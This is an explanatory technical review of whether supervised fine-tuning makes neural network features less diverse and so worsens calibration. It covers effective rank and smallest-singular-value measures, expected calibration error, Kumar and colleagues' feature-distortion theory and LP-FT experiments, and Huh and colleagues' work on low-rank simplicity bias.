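# Feature diversity loss during fine-tuning and its effect on calibration

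## Features, fine-tuning and calibration: the concepts and the proposed explanation

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a new, usually much smaller dataset after a longer first round of training, called pretraining. It is the usual way to adapt a general model to a particular task. For example, an image network can be fine-tuned to classify medical scans, and a language model that continues any text can be fine-tuned into an assistant that follows instructions. Fine-tuning usually improves accuracy on the new task, but fine-tuned models are often overconfident, meaning that their confidence in their answers is higher than their accuracy justifies.

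One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes a network's probabilities less trustworthy by making its features less diverse. Features are the numbers the network computes internally between input and answer, and they are less diverse when several of them carry much the same information. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) proposes this explanation for language models.

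### Features, heads and ways of fine-tuning

A typical classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an input into a vector h of some hundreds or thousands of features. The head, the final linear layer, holds one weight vector wₖ for each possible answer k and computes a score for that answer, the logit zₖ = wₖ · h. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, in the form that Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, use:

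pₖ = exp(wₖ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

The model's answer is the k with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The answer stays the same, but the confidence rises by 0.20.

Language models have the same structure. The extractor reads the text so far, and its output at the last token (a word or piece of a word) is the feature vector. The head uses this vector to compute probabilities for the next token. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measures features here, at the last token in the last layer. The main difference from an image classifier is size. Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 features and a head with about 256,000 possible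 answers, one for each token in its vocabulary.

Full fine-tuning continues gradient descent on all the weights, in both the extractor and the head, starting from their pretrained values. Linear probing freezes the extractor and trains only a new head, so the features cannot change. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compare these two methods with LP-FT, which first trains the head by linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole network.

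Language models are usually fine-tuned with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on pairs of prompts and answers. SFT minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to each correct token. The loss is computed only on the answer tokens, with the prompt as context. SFT is usually instruction tuning, in which the prompts are requests and the answers are good responses to them. It updates the weights of both the extractor and the head, so it is full fine-tuning in the terms above.

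How well a fine-tuned model does depends on where the test data come from. In-distribution (ID) data are new examples of the same kind as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from them. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, was pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It reached 98% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images but 82% on STL, another collection of photographs with mostly the same classes.

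The boundary between ID and OOD is less clear for language models. Li and colleagues count held-out examples from the SFT dataset as ID and a related but distinct dataset as OOD. The gap is wider in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, where Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune three open models on general instruction datasets and test them on GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 42 languages, some of which, such as Yoruba, do not occur in the fine-tuning data. They measure confidence by scoring each candidate answer by the likelihood the model assigns it, then normalizing the scores so that the probabilities of the four options sum to one. Much of the routine testing of language models is OOD in this broad sense, since many people test assistants on exam questions but few fine-tune them on such questions.

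### Measuring feature diversity

Feature diversity is the degree to which features carry separate information. To measure it, one runs M inputs through the extractor and records the d features for each. One then subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every feature has variance one. If H is the resulting table, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, the covariance matrix is

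Σ = HᵀH / M

The entry in row i and column j of the correlation matrix is the correlation between features i and j, so the diagonal entries are all one. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, are the variances of the features along d perpendicular directions. They always add up to d, so diversity depends on how evenly the variance is spread across these directions. If the features are entirely uncorrelated, the singular values all equal one.

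The smallest singular value, σ_min, is one measure of feature diversity. A value near zero means that some weighted combination of the features hardly varies from input to input, so at least one feature is predictable from the others. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2023) uses σ_min in a bound on calibration error.

The other measure, the effective rank, comes from signal processing. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, and a direction with a trace of variance counts for as much as the largest one. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, replace this count with a smooth one. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares pᵢ, and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

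effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank ranges from 1, when all the variance is in one direction, to the ordinary rank, when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Their example is a matrix of four features on a ring, where neighbouring features have correlation ρ and opposite ones ρ². At ρ = 0.5, the ordinary rank is still four, but the effective rank is about 3.1. Li and colleagues apply the same formula to language models under the name RankMe.

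The two measures can disagree badly. Consider two sets of four features, each feature with variance one:

| Correlation between any two features | Singular values | Smallest | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 0.01 | 0.01 | about 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 3.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | about 1.05 |

With correlations of −0.33, the four features nearly cancel when added together, so any three of them predict about 96% of the variance of the fourth. One feature is nearly redundant, but three directions remain in full use. With correlations of 0.99, the four features are nearly identical. The smallest singular value is 0.01 in both cases, so it does not distinguish mild redundancy from near-total collapse. The table also shows that a larger effective rank need not imply a relatively larger smallest singular value, although Oh and colleagues write that it does.

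In a large network the effective rank has the opposite weakness, because it barely changes when a single feature becomes redundant. Suppose Gemma2-2B had 2,304 perfectly uncorrelated features and one became an exact copy of another. The smallest singular value would drop from one to zero, while the effective rank would fall only from 2,304 to about 2,303. A finding about one measure therefore does not establish the same finding for the other, so it matters which one a study reports.

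Practical details also affect the numbers. Roy and Vetterli warn that methods based on minimizing a single small singular value are very sensitive to noise and ignore the rest of the spectrum. When there are fewer inputs than features, σ_min is always zero, because M points cannot span more than M directions. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only when they are computed the same way. Some studies, including that of Li and colleagues, centre the features without dividing by their standard deviations, so a few features with large variance can dominate the effective rank. Applying the formula to the feature table H instead of its covariance matrix replaces the singular values with their square roots, which are more even. The nearly identical features in the second row of the table would then have an effective rank of about 1.7 instead of 1.05.

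### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, express perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A well-calibrated model should get 80 of every 100 answers right when its confidence is 0.8. It need not be accurate overall. A model that guesses at random among four options and always reports a confidence of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated but right only a quarter of the time. Calibration can get worse if confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy, or if accuracy falls while confidence stays the same.

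A finite test set has too few answers at each exact confidence level to measure accuracy there, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as ten or fifteen intervals of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may involve only a handful of answers.

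The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the bin sizes into account. For n answers in bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf the average confidence there. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.70, a gap of 0.20, and in the second it is 0.60, with no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. For scale, Guo and colleagues found values between 0.04 and 0.10 for most of the networks they measured.

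Because the formula uses absolute gaps, errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If 36 of the 40 less confident answers were right instead of 24, the model would be underconfident in that bin by 0.30, and the ECE would rise to 0.24, even though average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 0.78. The ECE alone also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which requires the reliability diagram or at least the sign of the gaps.

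Temperature scaling, from Guo and colleagues, is one of several remedies for overconfidence that recur in the literature on fine-tuning. It divides all logits by one number T before the softmax, so the confidence becomes maxₖ softmax(z/T)ₖ. The chosen T is the one that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers confidence without changing any answers, because the order of the logits stays the same.

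Label smoothing changes the targets used in training. The usual target yₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Label smoothing replaces it with yₖ(1 − α) + α/K, where K is the number of possible answers and α is the smoothing rate. With four answers and α = 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the right answer and 0.025 for each wrong one, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.925 rather than one closer to 1.

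Self-distillation trains a student network to match the soft predictions of a teacher with the same architecture. The teacher may be an earlier copy of the network or, in the method of Oh and colleagues, a running average of the student's weights. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020) interprets self-distillation as label smoothing whose strength varies by example, with a softer target for an ambiguous picture than for a typical one.

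### The three links of the explanation

Huang and colleagues start with reliability diagrams for several open language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in English. The instruction-tuned versions are visibly more overconfident than the pretrained ones, although the instruction datasets differ from model to model. To explain this, they treat the supervised fine-tuning data as in-distribution and the exam as out-of-distribution.

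Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features the network learned in pretraining, that this change makes the features less diverse, and that lower diversity worsens calibration on data unlike the fine-tuning data. They cite earlier work for the first two steps, including Kumar and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features. For the third, they rely on Oh and colleagues' error bound, which grows as the smallest singular value shrinks. Each step needs its own evidence because one can hold when the next does not. For example, rotating all the feature vectors changes the features but not the singular values of their centred covariance matrix.

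The 2025 paper presents the chain as "justifying why" SFT can degrade calibration. Huang and colleagues repeat the argument almost word for word in their 2026 multilingual study, but they describe the loss of diversity as only "hinting why". Testing the first link requires comparing feature vectors for the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. Testing the second requires measuring the diversity of both sets of vectors. The third is harder to test because it requires models that differ in feature diversity but as little as possible in anything else that could affect their confidence.

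## How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Fine-tuning a network on one kind of data can lower its accuracy on other kinds, even when its pretrained features suit both. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to feature distortion. They argue that fine-tuning changes the features along some directions of the input but not others, so a head that fits the changed features gives wrong answers on the unchanged ones. They derive the effect in a small linear model and then look for it in image classifiers. Huang and colleagues rely on the distortion result for the first step in their own explanation.

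### A linear model of fine-tuning

The model has two linear layers. The feature extractor is a matrix B that turns an input x of d numbers into k features, Bx. The head is a vector v that combines the features into a single output, v · Bx. The task is regression, and the loss L is the sum of squared errors on the training examples. The correct outputs come from an ideal network of the same form, with extractor B★ and head v★. Its true weights are w★ = B★ᵀv★, so the correct output for x is w★ · x.

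Pretraining provides an extractor B₀ close to B★. The head v starts at v₀, which is zero or random, because the pretrained network had no head for the new task. The training inputs span only m of the d input dimensions. Kumar and colleagues suggest d = 10,000 and m = 5,000 as typical sizes, with 100 features. Many combinations of B and v therefore fit the training data perfectly, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. The analysis uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

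Let rᵢ = v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ be the error on training example i. The gradient of the loss with respect to the extractor is

∇L = 2 Σᵢ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

Every term in the gradient with respect to B contains a training input xᵢ. If an input u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then xᵢᵀu = 0, so the features Bu keep their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning, while the features of the training inputs change. A smaller learning rate slows this change but does not spread it to other directions.

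A uniform change would be harmless. If fine-tuning doubled every feature for every input, a head half as large would give the same outputs. An uneven change causes trouble because one head has to serve both the changed and the unchanged features. The head also cannot adjust independently, since gradient flow keeps the matrix

vvᵀ − BBᵀ

at its initial value. If the head grows from zero, the features must grow as well, and they can do so only along the directions in the training data.

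### A two-dimensional case

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so the correct output is the sum of the two input numbers. The model has one feature, with pretrained weights (0.707, 0.707). These point in the same direction as the true weights, so a head of 1.414 would make the output correct for every input. The head starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1.

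Linear probing changes only the head. It fits the example when v × 0.707 = 1, which gives v = 1.414 and recovers the true weights (1, 1). The prediction for (0, 1) is therefore correct, even though the training data contained no information about the second input number.

Full fine-tuning changes the head v and the first feature weight b₁. The second feature weight stays at 0.707 because the second input is zero in the training example. Gradient flow conserves v² − b₁², which starts at −0.5, and training stops when v × b₁ = 1. These two equations give v = 0.884 and b₁ = 1.132. For the input (0, 1), the network predicts 0.884 × 0.707 = 0.62, but the correct output is 1.

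The feature's growth helped fit the training example, so the head stopped growing before it was large enough for the second input number. Training further would not solve the problem. If the head reached 1.414, the conservation law would put b₁ at 1.58, and the prediction for the training example would be 2.24 instead of 1.

LP-FT starts full fine-tuning from the probed head. The training error is already zero there, so the gradient is zero and nothing moves. A head that starts part of the way, at 1, leaves a smaller error than a head that starts at 0:

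| Method | Final head | Final feature weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.62 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 1 | 1.132 | (0.884, 0.707) | 1 | 0.80 |
| LP-FT | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |

The network has one feature both before and after fine-tuning, so its effective rank and the smallest singular value of its standardized covariance matrix are 1 in both cases. Fine-tuning from a head of 0 lengthened the feature and rotated it by about 13 degrees. These changes caused a large error on the new input without reducing feature diversity. Distortion can therefore do harm even when the second link of the explanation, from changed features to less diverse ones, does not hold.

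With more features, the same conservation law allows some loss of diversity. If the pretrained features are uncorrelated and the head starts at zero, BBᵀ ends up as the identity matrix plus vvᵀ. Suppose there are two features, the final head gives each a weight of 0.707, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. The correlation between the features then rises from 0 to 0.33, and their effective rank falls from 2 to about 1.89. If the final head used only one feature, the two would stay uncorrelated. In this model, the effect of distortion on diversity depends on the head the task requires.

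### The lower bound on out-of-distribution error

The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues generalizes the two-dimensional case. At every moment of fine-tuning, the mean squared error on OOD data, L_ood, satisfies

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w★‖) / (1 + ‖w★‖)² − ε ]

The terms are as follows:

- Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the OOD inputs. Its smallest singular value is positive only if these inputs extend in every direction, including those missing from the training data. This σ_min describes the inputs, so it is unrelated to the σ_min that measures feature diversity.
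- θ is the largest angle between the directions to which the pretrained features respond and the space perpendicular to the training data. If some combination of features responds only to directions in the training data, cos θ is zero and the bound is empty.
- k is the number of features, and ‖w★‖ is the length of the true weight vector.
- φ² = |(v₀ · v★)² − (v★ · v★)²| measures how poorly the starting head matches the ideal one.
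- ε is an upper limit on the distance between the pretrained extractor and the ideal one, after the best possible rotation.

In the two-dimensional case, k = 1, cos θ = 0.707, φ = 2, ‖w★‖ = 1.414 and ε = 0. If Σ is the identity matrix, the bound is 0.24, and the actual root-mean-square error is 0.38. (The theorem assumes m + k < d, whereas here m + k = d, but the proof needs only m + k ≤ d.)

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the network had a very low OOD error at some moment of fine-tuning. On inputs perpendicular to the training data, the features still have their pretrained values, so the head must be close to v★. Since the head started far from v★, it must have moved a long way, and by the conservation law the features must have changed a lot along the training directions. With a head close to v★, those changed features give wrong outputs along the training directions, like the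 2.24 above, which contradicts the low OOD error. The argument holds at every moment of fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid the error.

The bound weakens as the pretraining error ε grows, because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning might cancel. When ε is large enough, the bound is negative and therefore trivially true. The theorem is thus informative mainly when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Two companion results compare fine-tuning with linear probing. As ε approaches zero, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of fine-tuning. On ID data, fine-tuning does better whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can adapt them to the task.

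The theory explains the failure of full fine-tuning better than it supports LP-FT. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT has zero OOD error covers only perfect pretrained features, and in that case the fine-tuning stage does nothing, as in the example. They call this "just a first cut result" and have no upper bound on the error for imperfect features.

### Ten distribution shifts

To test whether real networks behave this way, Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten pairs of ID and OOD image datasets. In DomainNet, for example, the networks trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. In Living-17, the bear class contained black bears and sloth bears in training, but brown bears and polar bears in testing. Most of the networks were ResNet-50s, but for the four ImageNet shifts Kumar and colleagues used a vision transformer from CLIP, a model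 pretrained on images with captions.

| Method | ID accuracy, average | OOD accuracy, average | DomainNet, OOD | CIFAR-10.1, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Fine-tuning beat linear probing on five of the six ID datasets but did worse on eight of the ten OOD datasets. The OOD gap averaged about seven points but varied widely, from 18 to 24 points on DomainNet and two of the ImageNet shifts to between 2.5 and 6 points on five other datasets. LP-FT had the best average on both ID and OOD data.

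Ordinary overfitting could also produce this gap, in which case stopping at the right moment would remove it. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, choosing the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the OOD data themselves. Fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Fine-tuning did better on one dataset, FMoW, with 40.2% against 37.1%. The networks there were trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. Overall, the results agree with the prediction that no stopping point makes up for the distortion.

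They also measured distortion directly, as the Euclidean distance between an image's feature vectors before and after fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images, compared with 0.0011 and 0.0009 under LP-FT. Fine-tuning moved ID features more than OOD features on every dataset except FMoW, where the OOD distance was larger (0.056 against 0.049).

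OOD features moved less than ID features, as the theory predicts, but the difference was smaller than predicted. In the linear model, features perpendicular to the training data do not move at all, whereas on Living-17 the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features. One reason may be that pictures of black bears and polar bears share most of their visual patterns, so few OOD directions are absent from the training data. The layers of a deep network also process all inputs with the same weights, so a change made for one image affects others. LP-FT reduced the distances far more, by a factor of about 17 on Living-17 and 30 on CIFAR-10. Some of this reduction may come from the smaller learning rates that tended to work best for LP-FT.

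The theory also predicts that fine-tuning should outperform linear probing when the pretrained features are weaker or the distribution shift is small. With features from a model that was ten percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on the OOD part of Living-17, compared with 66% for linear probing. On CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, fine-tuning was almost ten points more accurate. LP-FT was the best method on CIFAR-10.1, but it did not always match linear probing elsewhere. With a CLIP vision transformer on Living-17, it reached 86.1% on OOD images, compared with 81.5% for fine-tuning and 87.6% for linear probing.

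These results concern only accuracy and how far the features moved. Kumar and colleagues did not measure the rank or diversity of the features, or the models' calibration. The distances do not show whether diversity fell, because rotating all the features and collapsing them onto a few directions can move the feature vectors equally far.

### When the task needs a new feature

LP-FT prevents distortion in the linear model because the pretrained features are sufficient and probing finds the right head for them. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a task for which one feature is missing. Their network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. During pretraining, it learned m of the m + 1 features that determine the right answers, and it has to learn the last one during fine-tuning.

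One way to measure distortion is to fit a new head for the pretraining task after fine-tuning and record its error. In an experiment with 20 pretrained features and 4,000 examples, linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) did well at first and then became worse on test data. Its distortion ended up comparable to that of full fine-tuning. When a feature is missing, the probed head is wrong because it gives the existing features weights that partly compensate for the gap. Once the new feature appears, those weights have to change, and the existing features change with them, so LP-FT "only delays feature distortion".

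Two other methods preserved the features in this setting. Two-timescale training lets the head learn much faster than the extractor, and L2-SP penalizes the distance of the weights from their pretrained values. Kumar and colleagues had tried versions of both on Living-17, where LP-FT did better, with 82.6% OOD accuracy against 80.4% for a head that learned ten times faster and 80.0% for the penalty. The two results are compatible if Living-17 needs few new features. Linear probing alone reaches 96.5% accuracy on its ID images, so the pretrained features are nearly sufficient. The best protection against distortion therefore seems to depend on how much the network must learn for the task.

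Theory from a simpler setting is consistent with this. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive exact errors for diagonal linear networks, in which each input number has its own chain of weights. The scale of the initial weights in different layers determines whether fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features, refines them, or does both. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allow both, which helps when the new task depends on a subset of the pretrained features. Feature change is therefore not always harmful in this model, since it includes refinement.

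Noisy labels also limit LP-FT, since a good starting head does not stop the second stage from fitting wrong labels. *Label Noise* (2024) reports that, for one pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, LP-FT reached 94.1% accuracy and linear probing 92.5%. With the noisiest human labels, LP-FT fell to 65.0% and linear probing to 87.9%.

### Transformers and the size of the head

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the theory to transformers, the architecture of current language models. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. In this approximation, the features of an input x change by

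η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

where η is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting head and Θ measures how strongly a weight update for training input xᵢ affects the features of x. The vector δᵢ is the difference between the correct label, written as probabilities of one and zero, and the model's predicted probabilities. For a linear extractor, the formula reproduces the result of Kumar and colleagues that features perpendicular to the training data do not change.

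The formula also shows two ways probing first can reduce distortion. It can produce a head that already predicts well, which makes δᵢ small and corresponds to the original explanation. It can also produce a larger head. If V₀ is twice as large, one training step moves the features twice as far but changes the logits four times as much, so the network can fit the training data with half the feature change.

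Tomihari and Sato tested this with RoBERTa-base, a 2019 transformer, on 13 text classification datasets. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, linear probing raised the norm of the head from 0.78 to 31, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78. When they rescaled the head before fine-tuning, the features almost always changed less with a larger norm, though a large norm can also make the model overconfident. At the same norm, linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) still changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning, so the quality of the head seems to matter too. The theory covers a single pass through the data with small weight changes, so it is only a rough guide to longer training.

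They also found that the pretrained RoBERTa's feature vectors for different RTE inputs were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, moved the vectors apart and lowered the average to 0.759. Probing before fine-tuning kept it at 0.924. Cosine similarity without centring mostly reflects the average feature vector, so these values do not establish that diversity increased, but they do not look like a collapse.

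Distortion has also been linked to worse performance in federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) extends the linear theory to the case where each client fine-tunes the shared model on its own data. On DomainNet, stronger distortion was associated with larger drops in performance across all clients. Distortion may not have caused these drops, because clients with unusual data could have more distortion and larger drops.

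### Language models with a new head

Reward models are the closest equivalent in language modelling to the image experiments. A reward model scores answers by how much people would like them, and developers usually build one by replacing a language model's head with a new, randomly initialized one. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the distortion theory and keep the old head alongside the new one, so the features must support both scoring and text generation during training.

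With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 400,000 training comparisons, this raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment, an OOD test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 73.4% to 79.8%. ID accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 73.2%. The theory predicts a larger OOD gain, although Yang and colleagues point out that the extra training objective also reduces overfitting. Freezing the features gave the worst results, 63.8% ID and 66.4% on HHH-Alignment, whereas linear probing, which also freezes them, had done better than fine-tuning on most image shifts. The pretrained features of this model were probably not good enough for judging preferences.

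Moderate change also worked best in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned preferences from a weaker model's judgements. A penalty kept its features close to their pretrained values. A very strong penalty preserved the features best but restricted learning, and the best-performing model had moved further from its starting point.

Robot control models have a similar problem, because developers attach a new movement module to a pretrained vision-language model. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that gradients from a randomly initialized module can disturb the pretrained part, and proposes blocking them. *APT* (2026) trains the new module first and then the whole system, much like LP-FT, and this improved generalization in almost all settings.

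### Supervised fine-tuning of language models

SFT usually keeps the head from pretraining rather than starting with a random one. This head already predicts plausible next tokens, so the mismatch φ in the theorem is probably small from the start. The gradient argument still applies in the linear model, where features change only along directions in the training data. But the argument that the features must change a lot requires a large initial mismatch. Huang and colleagues cite the distortion result for SFT, where this condition is doubtful.

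An experiment with reinforcement learning supports the doubt. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) took Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after SFT and trained it further to get higher scores from a reward model. In one version, Tomihari trained only the head at first. This sped up learning, but the features then changed as much as they did without the extra stage, and the norm of the head hardly changed. Both mechanisms that reduce distortion in LP-FT were therefore missing. This is only indirect evidence about SFT, because reinforcement learning has a different objective.

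Studies that compare language models before and after supervised fine-tuning find changes in the features, but the size of the changes depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned activations stayed above 0.96 in all layers. For vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.96 still allows a difference of 28% of that length. The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few concepts from a large dictionary. The similarity between these representations fell steeply as fine-tuning progressed, and some concepts unrelated to the task changed. Part of the fall may come from the autoencoder, because one trained on the original model can work poorly on a fine-tuned one.

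*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far the average feature vector moves on a set of prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B, the proposed method moved it less than standard SFT did on most benchmarks. Shifting the average alone does not change feature diversity, because the covariance matrix does not depend on the mean.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of uneven change in language models. The study defines a direction for each of several alignment-related concepts as the average difference between the activations for positive and negative examples. SFT shifted and compressed several of these directions, while others, such as the one for stereotypes, remained fairly stable. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers left most of them intact. The shifts correlated strongly with changes in the models' behaviour. Compression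 along a few chosen directions is closer to a loss of diversity than the other changes are, but the remaining directions could have gained variance at the same time, and only the full set of singular values can show whether they did.

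## Why training favours low-rank features, and what Huh and colleagues showed

Huang and colleagues cite three works for the second link of the explanation, from changed features to less diverse ones. One of these, "Huh et al., 2024", is about how similar different networks are to one another. An earlier paper with the same first author, on the bias of deep networks towards low-rank features, fits the claim more closely. Neither paper compares the diversity of a network's features before and after fine-tuning.

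### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes increasingly represent the world in the same way. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts are like the shadows, and the researchers hypothesize that networks trained on enough of either recover the same underlying structure.

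Two networks may have different numbers of features with different meanings, so Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They run the same inputs through both networks and find the k nearest neighbours of each input in each feature space. If S(i) and T(i) are the two sets of neighbours for input i, then

alignment = average over i of |S(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, scoring each pair of models by the share of ten nearest neighbours they had in common. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so the two lists of ten neighbours shared fewer than two on average. Randomly chosen neighbours would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment. The trend of better language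 models aligning better depends on the measure. It was very weak in their first attempts with a measure that compares all pairs of inputs, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data. They expect this last tendency, called simplicity bias, to be stronger in larger networks. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a compatible result on small image datasets, where a complexity measure based on effective rank fell as the networks grew. But that result comes from comparing networks of different sizes, so it may not apply to fine-tuning, which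 does not change a network's size.

In the one comparison that involved fine-tuning, CLIP models aligned with language models better than other vision models did, but their alignment weakened after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification. This is evidence that fine-tuning changed the features, but it does not show that they became less diverse.

Alignment and diversity can change independently. Randomly shuffling the feature vectors among images would leave the covariance matrix unchanged but reduce alignment to chance. Adding an exact copy of each feature to a network would keep every image's neighbours the same, but the smallest singular value would drop to zero. The citation therefore does not establish the second link.

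### Why deeper networks favour low rank

In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) conjecture that deep networks have a larger share of weight settings that produce features of low effective rank than shallow networks do. Training a deep network would then be more likely to end at such a setting, even if the loss does not reward low rank.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear network, where the layers multiply into a single matrix. Suppose each layer doubles its input along one direction and leaves it unchanged along another. One layer has singular values 2 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.89. The product of four such layers has singular values 16 and 1, and its effective rank is only 1.25. Layers with random weights do not share the same directions in this way, but Huh and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite width, adding layers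 still never raises the effective rank of the product.

To test the conjecture, they drew 4,096 random sets of weights for networks of 1 to 16 layers, with 32 units per layer. Deeper networks, linear or not, tended to have a lower effective rank. They computed effective rank from cosine similarities between inputs and left out the exponential in its formula, so a reported value of 2 corresponds to about 7.4 directions.

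The pattern persisted after training with several optimizers and even with random search, which tried 100,000 random networks and kept the best. In another experiment, shallow linear networks started with weights as low in rank as those of a 32-layer network. They still ended with a higher effective rank than deep ones, so the initial rank did not explain the difference.

### When low rank helps

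Adding ordinary layers also lets a network compute more functions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of rank. Huh and colleagues therefore replaced single weight matrices with products of several matrices, without any nonlinear step between them. The expanded network can compute the same functions, but it has a stronger bias towards low rank.

| Network and dataset | Matrices per original layer | Original accuracy | Accuracy with added linear layers |
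|---|---|---|---|
| 6-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 6-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 57.0% | 63.5% |
| AlexNet (8 layers), ImageNet | 2 | 57.3% | 59.1% |
| ResNet10, ImageNet | 2 | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 2 | 67.3% | 67.7% |

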